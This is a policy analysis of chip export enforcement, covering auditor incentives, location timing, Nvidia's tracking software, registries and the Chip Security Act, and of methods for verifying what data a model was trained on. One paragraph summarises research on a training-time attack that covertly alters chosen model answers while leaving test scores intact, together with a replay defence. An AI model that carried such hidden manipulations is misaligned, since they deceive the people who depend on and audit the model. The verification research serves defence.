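In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (March 2026), Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a market in chip audits. Importers of certain goods would have to hire an auditor accredited by BIS, which would also approve the audit plan. Auditors could be accounting firms, inspection companies or new specialists. They would visit data centres at random, count the servers, examine a few closely and report suspected violations to BIS. BIS could require an audit as a licence condition, or waive the licence for importers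 that accept one.

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months. They put the cost at $2.5 million a year, or about $3,000 per visit.

| Feature | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Export-auditor proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Plant | Researchers, at random | Importer |
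| Who pays | Plant | Central pool | Importer |
| Fee | Market price | Fixed, covers the work | Market price |
| Official certification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Back-checks | None | 20% of readings | None specified |
| Pay for accuracy | None | Second year | None specified |
| Visits | Arranged in advance | Arranged in advance | Random |

The proposal resembles Gujarat's old rules, which failed, in the features that the experiment changed. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates, yet plants found auditors who would report what the plants wanted. Price competition, which Aarne and Grunewald expect to produce cheaper methods, had pushed the price of an audit in Gujarat below the cost of doing one. Penalties for departing from the approved plan would apply to an auditor who skips a visit, but not to one who visits and then approves a hall full of dummies.

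The 95% estimate also holds only if auditors report honestly. Under Gujarat's old rules, auditors hid roughly two-thirds of violations, judging by the gap between reported and measured compliance. If each data centre kept one auditor and export auditors hid diversion as often, the chance that BIS would hear about it would fall from 95% to about a third. Under Gujarat's new rules, auditors hid about one violation in seven. If export auditors hid diversion at that rate, the chance would be slightly above 80%.

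One argument for letting importers choose their auditors is that a large inspection company has a global reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in a market with few of them, but add that recent American experience shows this isn't enough. Who employs the auditors also matters. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways in which a clothing brand obtained auditors for its suppliers' factories, and found that the brand's own staff recorded more violations. But that brand was a buyer protecting its name, whereas Super Micro was checking a customer whose orders it wanted, and one of its own managers allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor.

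Adding the missing features would be cheap. BIS could charge importers about $2.50 per chip per year, pay auditors from that fund and assign them at random. Back-checking a fifth of the visits would add 168 visits a year per million chips and raise the charge to about $3. BIS may not be the right body to do the back-checks. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi 2026) describes a Commerce Department audit which found that officials were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up. Outside colleges did the back-checks in Gujarat, and BIS could similarly hire a firm and bar it from ordinary chip audits.

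Aarne and Grunewald estimate that running the programme would take 6 to 14 full-time BIS employees, but they call this estimate highly uncertain. In a later paper, Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but acknowledge that they based their ratings on judgement rather than tests. No accreditation system existed when they wrote. Random assignment would not help much if auditors accepted end-use certificates and letters of assurance without the corroboration that NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) recommends.

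### From a fixed factory to a movable server

Back-checks are harder to interpret for chips than for factories. A factory stays in place and keeps polluting, so a second reading ten days later measures much the same thing, but an owner can move servers the morning after an audit. If a back-check then finds an empty rack, the auditor may have lied or the owner may have moved the machines, and cutting the auditor's pay could punish an honest report. Back-checks on chips would have to follow within a day or two, or rely on evidence the auditor collected during the visit, such as responses from running machines.

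Avellar and Grunewald suggest another way to check movable goods. BIS would give an owner 24 to 48 hours to send in a chip with a particular serial number, perhaps to a nearby American embassy. A chip already in China would be hard to return in time. The owner might send a different chip with a false number, so embassy staff would need training to recognise a substitute.

Late discovery is also less useful for chips than for pollution. A polluter exposed this year can pollute less next year, but diverted chips may never be recovered. The main benefit of finding them missing after six months is that suppliers can refuse the buyer's next order, though the buyer may not place one.

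The money at stake is also far greater than in Gujarat, where the gap between the best and worst pay was about $350 per audit. At November 2026 asking prices, the mark-up on one smuggled B300 server was about $2.45 million, almost as much as the proposed programme would pay all its auditors in a year to watch a million chips. No affordable bonus could compete with a share of that mark-up. Random assignment would still help if the owner learned the auditor's name only on arrival, because there would be little time to arrange a bribe. Sending two people from different firms would make bribery harder. The auditor would also need to fear prison or the loss of a valuable business.

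Higher profits also make displacement more likely. If BIS audited only large data centres, diverters could turn to small ones or rent computing time abroad. The programme would therefore need an independent estimate of total diversion, because violations could fall at audited sites simply because diverters had moved elsewhere.

BIS could test auditors before relying on them. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For example, a cooperative data centre could replace ten servers with dummies before a visit, without telling the auditor. This would catch careless auditors but not those who would take a bribe, because a cooperative data centre has no reason to offer one.

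## Tests of hardware checks: location, identity and chip registries

An auditor has to travel to a data centre, and its owner may bribe the auditor or move the servers afterwards. A regulator can instead check a running chip from another country in a fraction of a second, by sending it a message and timing the reply. The reply time shows the farthest away the chip could be, and a secret key inside the chip shows which chip replied. Researchers have tested both methods, but only on small numbers of chips whose operators were not trying to cheat.

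### How a reply limits the distance

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a method that uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. A check has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it, and sends back the signature.
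3. The server stops the timer and confirms that the signature came from that chip's key.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be new each time, or someone could record one reply and send it again later. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in ms ÷ 2)

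If the chip's reply to a server takes 10 ms, the chip is at most 1,000 km from that server. Repeating the test with several servers gives a circle around each one, and the chip must be inside all of them.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because a signal can't travel through fibre quickly enough to return from far away in that time. A slow reply doesn't establish the chip's distance, because a congested network or the chip's owner may have delayed it. IAPS notes that an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul.

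In IAPS's worked example, a Japanese company buys a chip and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. If the chip is in a Tokyo data centre, the round trip takes 9.33 ms, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka and can't be in China. If the company resells the chip to a data centre in Shanghai, the round trip takes 48.48 ms, so the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka, an area that includes Japan and much of China. The regulator then knows only that the owner has failed to show that the chip is in Japan. A workable rule would therefore set a maximum reply time and have the regulator investigate owners whose chips can't meet it.

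The formula treats any time the chip spends signing as travel time. If signing takes 5 ms, the limit grows by 500 km, which can make an honest owner's chip look too far away but never makes a distant chip look near. Signals sent through air or space could make a distant chip look near, because they travel faster, at about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious regulator could use that speed instead, but the Tokyo chip's circle would then grow to about 1,400 km and just reach Shanghai. IAPS estimates from some experiments with real timings that perhaps more than half of the checks on properly located chips would then be inconclusive. Placing a server in Tokyo would solve the problem for that chip.

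The method is much easier to use when the landmark server is far from the places it must rule out. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,800 km from the Chinese mainland and Hainan, so a server there could rule out both with any reply that arrives within 18 ms. Taipei is less than 200 km away, so a server there would need a reply within about 2 ms to rule out the mainland.

Satellite positioning would be more precise, but GPS signals are easy to fake and often don't penetrate data centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Timing needs more cooperation from the owner than the four steps describe. According to an unsigned design note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, owners would have to open their firewalls to the landmark servers, and an ordinary processor in the same machine would have to pass on the messages. The note recommends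 taking about 20 measurements and using the fastest, since congestion can only add time. It also recommends repeating the check over hours or days before accusing anyone.

### What researchers have measured

The method had been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 by September 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Supporters of chip tracking often cite this demonstration, as Dorsey (2026) does in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary and give no figures for its accuracy, so the demonstration is evidence that an H100 can answer such a challenge, but not of how accurately the answer locates the chip.

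Alpay and Alpay (2026) published actual distances in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented AI chips from cloud providers and timed signals between the machines and public measuring points around the world. They then checked whether the timings were consistent with the data centre the provider had named, and with 11 decoy locations.

| Rented machine | Measuring points used | Result | Decoys ruled out |
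|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| Machine said to be in Sofia | 30 | Smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |

The precision depended on how close the nearest measuring point was. For the B200, one point got a reply in 0.79 ms, which put the machine within 79 km of it. In the Sofia test, the timings could not rule out Reykjavik. Alpay and Alpay discarded a 169th measuring point in the B200 test because it reported a reply that was impossibly fast for its registered location. An enforcement agency would therefore need to know for certain where its own measuring servers are.

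These distances are promising, but the B200 test timed replies from the rented computer's network connection rather than signed replies from the chip. The providers also had no reason to interfere. Alpay and Alpay recommend the method for cooperative hosts, since an uncooperative host can cut the power or refuse to run the test.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to identify individual chips by tiny manufacturing differences, to avoid relying on a secret key that someone might extract. In their program, different parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from one chip to another. Each challenge includes a number that changes the race, so an owner can't reuse an old result.

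Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 chips and ran the program 20 times on each. They used most of the runs to register the chips and the rest to try to recognise them. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time. They have not tested whether the fingerprints survive transport, temperature changes or years of use, or whether they stay distinct among many thousands of chips.

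The program's slowness is a bigger obstacle. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, hundreds of times longer than the signal's journey. A variation of 0.1% in the running time would be 2.9 ms, which would add 290 km of uncertainty. A cheat who made the program run 1% faster could hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge this weakness, and for now their fingerprint is more useful as a test of identity than as part of a distance measurement.

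### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia privately demonstrated its own location software in late 2025, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. The software, which customers could choose to install, used the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate which country a chip was in. Nvidia made the product, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026, presenting it mainly as a way for data centres to watch for overheating, faults and idle chips (NVIDIA, 2026).

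The software runs on the customer's servers and sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service. Nvidia has published the code for the program on the servers so customers can inspect it. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a certificate built into each chip during manufacture signs the readings, which include network delay. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that cryptographic proof of a chip's authenticity works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. That excludes the older H100 and H200, which are involved in several of the smuggling prosecutions.

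When the software was optional, it could do little against smuggling. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an operator could decline to take part. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they had to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November it extended the requirement to "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI, outside the United States.

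Nvidia says the system covers more than 100,000 chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). That is fewer than the hundreds of thousands Nvidia runs in its own cloud service. Nvidia has not disclosed when the new requirement starts or how it will establish location during audits. It also has not specified a penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia can presumably withhold future chips, but that would not deter a shell company that needs only one delivery.

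A customer could also install the software on most of its chips but not on the ones it has sold. Nvidia would notice only if it compared the chips that report with a list of those the customer received, and it might not have that list for chips bought through resellers.

The technology itself is cheap. IAPS estimated that a few dozen landmark servers could cover the globe, and that setting them up and running them for several years would cost less than $1 million in total. But Avellar and Grunewald estimate $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, plus up to $1 million to develop the chips' software. Even their lowest figure would pay for more than 380 servers at IAPS's highest annual cost per server, so they may be assuming a denser network.

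### Chips that do not answer

Avellar and Grunewald point out that location checks miss any diversion between export and installation, because the chip has no power or network connection during shipping and storage. Many of the alleged schemes involve diversion at this stage. In the Super Micro case, for instance, the servers allegedly went on to China from a warehouse, where they could not have responded to a landmark server.

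After installation, an owner can keep a chip off the internet or delay its replies. More capable opponents might extract keys, interfere with network timing or take over a landmark server. IAPS expects the method to deter companies that fear being caught but not to stop a determined government. It recommends placing more servers near high-risk areas and combining the checks with a list of where each chip should be.

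With that list, a regulator can see which chips should have replied but didn't. If the regulator knows that a company received 500 chips in March and had to connect them by June, 500 missing replies in July are a good reason to visit. Missing replies aren't proof of diversion, because some of the chips may be broken or waiting for a building to get electricity. But they help inspectors decide where to go, which is valuable to an agency that can visit only a small fraction of sites.

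### Signed replies instead of stickers

An attestation is a cryptographic reply that proves a device's identity or state. It is much harder to forge than a serial number printed on a label, which anyone can move to another machine, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case. Even with a perfect label, a dummy server can't produce a valid signature because it has no key.

Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation to check that a chip runs approved internal software. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, the platform compares the chip's signed report with reference values and certificates from Nvidia. Anyone who relies on the result therefore has to trust that Nvidia issues certificates correctly and keeps its signing keys safe, and that nobody has extracted the chip's own key. Tee and Happel note that Nvidia did not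 design the security system behind these keys to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip.

An attestation shows that a particular key is in use somewhere, but not that the chip is in the machine being inspected. The inspector could rule out a reply from elsewhere by disconnecting the rack from outside networks before requesting the attestation. Attestation also requires power, so it doesn't work on servers in unopened boxes. An owner could delay the test by saying that the servers are waiting for installation, though a year-long delay for 2,000 servers would be hard to explain.

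### What keeps a chip registry true

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners, and IAPS would also record where each chip is supposed to run. With such a registry, the Shanghai lender that accepted Gigabyte's sample server as security for a loan could have looked up the serial number and found it listed under a customer in Malaysia.

IAPS compares a chip registry to the registers that mobile networks use to block stolen phones. Every phone has an identification number, and a network can refuse to connect one that its owner has reported stolen. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a stolen phone needs a network, whereas an AI chip can work inside a private data centre without anyone else's approval. A chip registry would depend on owners wanting something else it controls, such as repairs, loans or more chips.

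The manufacturer's first registry entry is the easiest to get right. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips continuously from a starting point such as the factory, rather than trying to find them later. Each resale makes errors more likely because a reseller that diverts chips can register an invented buyer. Requiring the buyer to confirm the purchase would help only if the buyer is real and independent of the reseller. The registry would therefore also need evidence from the chip itself, such as a signed reply from its new location within a set period.

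A registry also needs to check reports of broken chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, owners of a million chips would honestly report about 4,500 as broken every year. If the registry accepted such reports without evidence, an owner could report chips as broken while they were working in another country. Asking owners to return broken chips to the manufacturer would prevent most of these false reports.

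A registry also needs help from the countries where resales occur. BIS can demand records from American exporters, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every foreign government would cooperate on re-exports. Without that help, the registry would cover first sales more completely than the later sales where diversion usually happens.

### Sending back a random chip

Random return requests would also test a registry by giving an owner a day or two to deliver a particular chip to an American embassy. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They would require the owner to use an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, to reduce the risk that the chip comes from an unauthorised place. A flight from southern China to Singapore takes only a few hours, so a chip could arrive on time from the wrong country. The courier's record of where it collected the parcel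 is better evidence of the chip's location than the arrival time.

The check is strong because the owner has to produce the actual chip and can't choose which one. If 5% of a data centre's chips are missing, 59 random requests have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS lend owners a substitute, and argue that returning chips would add little to the work of replacing faulty ones. The added work would be small if BIS spreads its requests thinly over many owners. But a data centre with 2,000 chips would normally replace about nine faulty chips a year, and 59 requests would be more than six times that number.

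Attestation would help embassy staff spot substitute chips. They could install a chip in a test machine and have it cryptographically sign a number, rather than rely on its label. No government currently asks owners to send in chips to enforce export controls, so there is no evidence yet of how often honest owners would miss the deadline because of customs, holidays or a lost parcel.

### Watching by video

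Avellar and Grunewald describe two kinds of video inspection. The first uses fixed cameras that the data centre can't easily tamper with. Each camera has its own cryptographic certificate, adds the time and place to its recording, and is within view of another camera. In the second, an employee carries a camera through the building while a remote auditor gives instructions.

Nuclear and weapons inspectors have used fixed cameras for years. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts them in containers that reveal tampering, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. Data centres may find suitable cameras harder to buy, because the agency's are not on general sale and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the commercial model they considered records location or time in the required way.

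Computer-generated video is a newer problem. During a video walkthrough, an auditor can make it harder to use a prepared recording by asking the employee to hold up a code, turn down a particular aisle or open a server. But software that generates convincing video in real time could still show these actions. Even genuine video has the same weakness as the photographs in the Super Micro case, because a well-made dummy looks like a server. The auditor would learn more by choosing a machine on screen and requesting an attestation from it.

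### Trackers in shipments

An exporter or investigator could hide a small tracking device in a shipment to report its position during the journey, while the chips have no power. In June 2026, a group of companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology supported chip security legislation (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). The legislation would presumably bring them customers.

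A tracker reports only its own position, so it stops being useful if someone repacks the goods and leaves it behind. Placing it inside the server makes that less likely, but diverters may search for it, and metal cases can block its signal. Its battery also limits how long it works. Trackers are therefore better for discovering a diversion route from a few suspicious shipments than for monitoring every chip. If one server from a batch of 100 turns up in Shenzhen, investigators have a reason to look for the other 99.

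### Expert ratings and the role of the host state

Avellar and Grunewald used their own judgement to rate the effectiveness of each of their proposed checks as high, medium or low. A high rating means state-backed buyers, companies using shell firms and specialist smuggling brokers would all find the check difficult to evade. A medium rating means a sophisticated opponent could get round it.

Their high rating for location timing looks generous. They list several ways to defeat it, and IAPS concluded that moderately advanced opponents could manipulate it, which seems closer to their definition of medium. The high rating is more convincing for a system that also has a registry and treats missing replies as a reason to investigate. They also rate random returns highly, although nobody has tried them for export control. That rating is easier to accept because the method requires the chip itself.

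The checks also differ in how much they need from the country where the chips are, which matters most in a weakly governed jurisdiction.

| Check | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | What a successful check shows | Dependence on the host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location timing | High | The chip's key replied from within a certain distance | Low: the state only has to leave the connection open |
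| Attestation | Not rated separately | A genuine chip's key is in use | Low from a distance; higher if inspectors need permission to visit |
| Registry | Not rated separately | The claim matches earlier entries | Low for the first sale; high for local resales |
| Random return | High | The owner could produce that chip quickly | Moderate: customs and the foreign ministry must allow it |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Equipment is visible at the site | Low to moderate: the state must allow the video to leave the country |
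| Video walkthrough | Medium | Staff could show the chosen equipment | Low to moderate, for the same reason |
| Hidden tracker | Not rated | The tracker reached a certain place | Low in practice, but the state may object to covert tracking |

A supplier can often require checks by contract instead of relying on the host state's authority. It can refuse to sell to a company that won't install location software or accept cameras, regardless of local law.

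### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location or inventory check for advanced chips that leave the United States. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By November it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for more than half a century, and the president has to sign it. The administration had not endorsed the measure as of 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in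 defense bill* (2026).

The Act does not prescribe a technology. An August 2025 version (US House of Representatives, 2025) gave the Commerce Department a year to require a "feasible and appropriate" mechanism on chips before their export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. If the final text keeps that deadline, the requirement may not take effect until late 2027. Chips already abroad would come under it only when they changed hands or crossed another border, and smugglers would not report these movements.

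An earlier draft, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed acceptable mechanisms, including location timing, periodic audits at the buyer's site, and certificates from American-based companies that control the chips. Eastland describes the current bill as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, so it may still allow such alternatives. That flexibility helps data centres that must stay offline for security. It could also let an exporter comply with an inventory count like the one in the Super Micro case, unless the Commerce Department sets stricter standards.

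Nvidia's best-known objection is the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring kill switches or features that restrict where a chip works. This answers the kill switch objection, but not the whole security argument. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the location feature itself could give attackers a way in. Any added software carries that risk, though Nvidia now requires some customers to install such software anyway.

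Nvidia also has a commercial reason to worry about how location checks look to foreign buyers. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned the company about possible backdoors, which Nvidia strongly denies having. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before they could connect. Foreign buyers might therefore see location checks as a first step towards remote control, even though the current bill does not allow it.

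The argument that tracking is impractical has become much weaker. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia did not confirm this account. Its decision in November to require Fleet Intelligence shows that it considers tracking practical for at least some customers, but the system's resistance to deliberate cheating remains untested.

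Nvidia argued in October that the authorities and the press had found only an "insignificant" amount of diversion compared with the computing power China already has. The indictment in the Super Micro case alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in a few weeks. That amount seems significant even if China has far more computing power.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, raises a more lasting objection, that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or training a model for a Chinese one. Hoefer also expects honest companies to bear most of the cost while smugglers find ways around the system. The low cost estimates weaken the second point, but the first is correct. Congress has tried to address it separately, through remote-access provisions in the AI Overwatch Act, another bill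 attached to the defence package. Enforcing those provisions will require records of who rents the chips, and landmark servers cannot supply them.

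## Tests of training-data claims: what a model or a training record can prove

A dispute over training data can concern whether a developer trained a model on a particular file, or whether that file was what its supplier claimed, such as a recording of a speaker who had agreed to its sale. A finished model and its training records contain a good deal of evidence about which files the developer used, but almost none about whether a speaker agreed. A developer can therefore pass every test of its training records even if a vendor obtained the data by fraud.

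### Proof-of-Training-Data

If the developer cooperates, a verifier could repeat the whole training run and see whether it produces the same model. That would cost as much as the original training. Small hardware differences also mean that no two runs end with exactly the same weights, the numbers that make up a model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper protocol called Proof-of-Training-Data:

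1. The developer calculates a hash of every item in the dataset. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the file. The hashes determine the model's random starting weights and the order in which it trains on the data.
2. The developer trains the model and saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
3. The developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
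4. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of recent training on the data listed for that interval.
5. The verifier re-runs a few intervals, especially suspicious ones, and compares the results with the checkpoints.

The hashes in step 1 stop a developer that used forbidden data from finding a permitted dataset, or a convenient ordering of one, that leads to the same final weights. Because of the hashes, changing one item reshuffles all the data, so the developer has to start the search again.

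Step 4 relies on a temporary effect of training. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. The verifier measures this with the model's loss, which is higher when its predictions are worse:

memorisation of a text = average loss on held-out texts − loss on that text

Suppose the average loss on held-out texts is 3.2 at two successive checkpoints, while the loss on a listed text falls from 3.2 to 3.0. The listed text's memorisation score then rises from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the developer trained on it between the two checkpoints. Because a single text is weak evidence, the test averages scores over many texts. In the experiments, a 1% sample of the data was enough.

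Choi and colleagues tested the protocol mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18 intervals. The protocol detected a false record that joined two separate training runs and another that contained fake checkpoints made by blending real ones. It could also flag intervals in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the listed data.

Extra data was harder to detect. The memorisation test can't find it, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try. When the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% of computer code, to one interval, the weights moved further than usual and a re-run exposed the difference. A smaller addition could escape detection. If a developer hides extra data in one of the 18 intervals without moving the weights noticeably, a verifier who re-runs two at random has an 11% chance of choosing the right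 one. A single novel would be a tiny addition, and Choi and colleagues acknowledged that the protocol could not yet detect copyright violations.

The memorisation and ordering tests used about 1.3% as much computation as training, but this figure excludes re-runs. The verifier also needed hardware that could reproduce parts of the training, and the developer had to trust the verifier with confidential data and weights. The protocol did not apply to reinforcement learning, now a common stage of training, because the developer can't list the data for that stage in advance.

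### Random replays and signed records

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a contractor makes small, targeted changes during training that alter chosen answers but leave overall test scores almost unchanged. The attack got past the original Proof-of-Training-Data protocol in at least one setting, and also past an older protocol, Proof-of-Learning.

Su and colleagues' own protocol has a committee replay random intervals of training and compare the gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights. Different graphics chips produce slightly different gradients even when everyone is honest, so the researchers first measured how large those differences normally are. No attack they tried succeeded against this check, which added 14.3% to the total computation. The protocol would suit a hospital that hires a contractor to train a model on the hospital's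 data, but it would be less acceptable to a developer that treats its dataset as a trade secret, because the committee has to see the data. Most of the committee must also be honest, so the contractor should not choose its members.

Another approach is to record evidence during training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which software on the developer's machines records hashes of the data and a fingerprint of the weights at every step. Each signed entry depends on the previous one, so nobody can later delete or change an entry unnoticed. A verifier with access to the full record can check whether a given text was in the training data. For a model with two billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

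The signing program is the weak point, because it runs on a computer that the developer controls. The faster version of the system relies on scrambling the program's code to stop the developer from altering or copying it, and a developer with a lot to hide might spend months trying to get around this. The search for absent texts also misses translations and paraphrases, because a hash can match only exact fragments.

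The developer could instead train on someone else's platform. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a working platform where customers upload data and settings but can't run their own code. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a record of the job. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

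Those jobs ran on one computer with a consumer graphics card, and the prototype supports only a few simple kinds of model. A leading developer would probably refuse to give up its training code. The signature is also weak evidence if the developer owns the platform or can easily switch to another, for the same reason that audited firms should not choose their own auditors.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

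A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, the developer could prove that a particular dataset and training procedure produced a particular set of weights, while keeping the data and weights secret. Checking the proof can take less than a second, but creating it is slow.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects figures for the resources several systems need, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) reports a much lower figure for a system called zkDL. The table also includes a system for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025).

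| System | What the proof covers | Size of model | Time to create the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million weights | 328 seconds |
| zkDL | One training step | 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
| Akgül and colleagues | One step of training a small add-on to a language model | Not comparable | 17 to 31 seconds |
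| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on chosen texts | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds |

The GPT-2 training run in Choi and colleagues' experiments had 18,000 steps. Proving that many steps at Kaizen's speed would take 184 days, even for a model with a twelfth as many weights. At zkDL's speed, it would take less than five hours. The comparison is rough because the systems use different kinds of network, but none of these speeds is close to fast enough to prove the full training of a large language model, which Liang and colleagues call impractical with current techniques. For small models, the cost can be reasonable. Balan and colleagues report that a copyright audit with ZKAudit cost $108, and a much more thorough audit cost $8,456.

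Liang and colleagues' proof is fast because it leaves out training. The developer first commits to a model by publishing a cryptographic value that fixes the weights without revealing them. An auditor then chooses texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. This prevents the developer from substituting a cleaner model for the audit. But the auditor, like outsiders, still has to decide whether a low loss means that the developer trained on the text.

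### Why a low loss is weak evidence

Membership inference means using a model's behaviour to judge whether a text was in its training data. The simplest method treats an unusually low loss on the text as a sign that it was. The difficulty is estimating how low the loss would have been if the model had not been trained on the text.

Suppose a newspaper tests a model on 1,000 of its articles published before the developer finished collecting data, and on 1,000 published afterwards, which the model can't have trained on. It sets the threshold for suspicion so that only 10 of the newer articles score below it, so the false-positive rate appears to be 1%. Of the older articles, 300 score below the threshold, which looks like strong evidence that the model trained on the newspaper's work.

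But the older articles describe events that many other websites had also covered by then. The model might predict 300 of them well even if the developer had excluded the newspaper. In that case, the true false-positive rate for older articles is 30%, and the result is not evidence that the developer trained on the newspaper. To distinguish 1% from 30%, the newspaper would need similar older articles that the developer left out, and only the developer knows which those are. Testing more articles would not help, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from a poor comparison.

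*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this problem affects any such test, including future ones. A sound estimate of the false-positive rate would require retraining the model without the disputed text, which an outsider can't do. Comparing the published text with unpublished drafts is also unreliable. In the paper's hypothetical example, J. K. Rowling picks the name "Harry Potter" at random over "Leo Osborne". A model trained on none of the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published name, because reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites use it often.

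Sometimes there is no clear answer to whether a text was in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it, and that a paraphrase inside the data may preserve sensitive information without matching the original.

Researchers can measure the accuracy of membership inference when a model's makers have published all its training data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for the OLMo 2 language models. The researchers matched texts from the training data with unseen texts of similar quality, date and vocabulary. A program using only the words in the texts, and not the model, could not tell the two groups apart.

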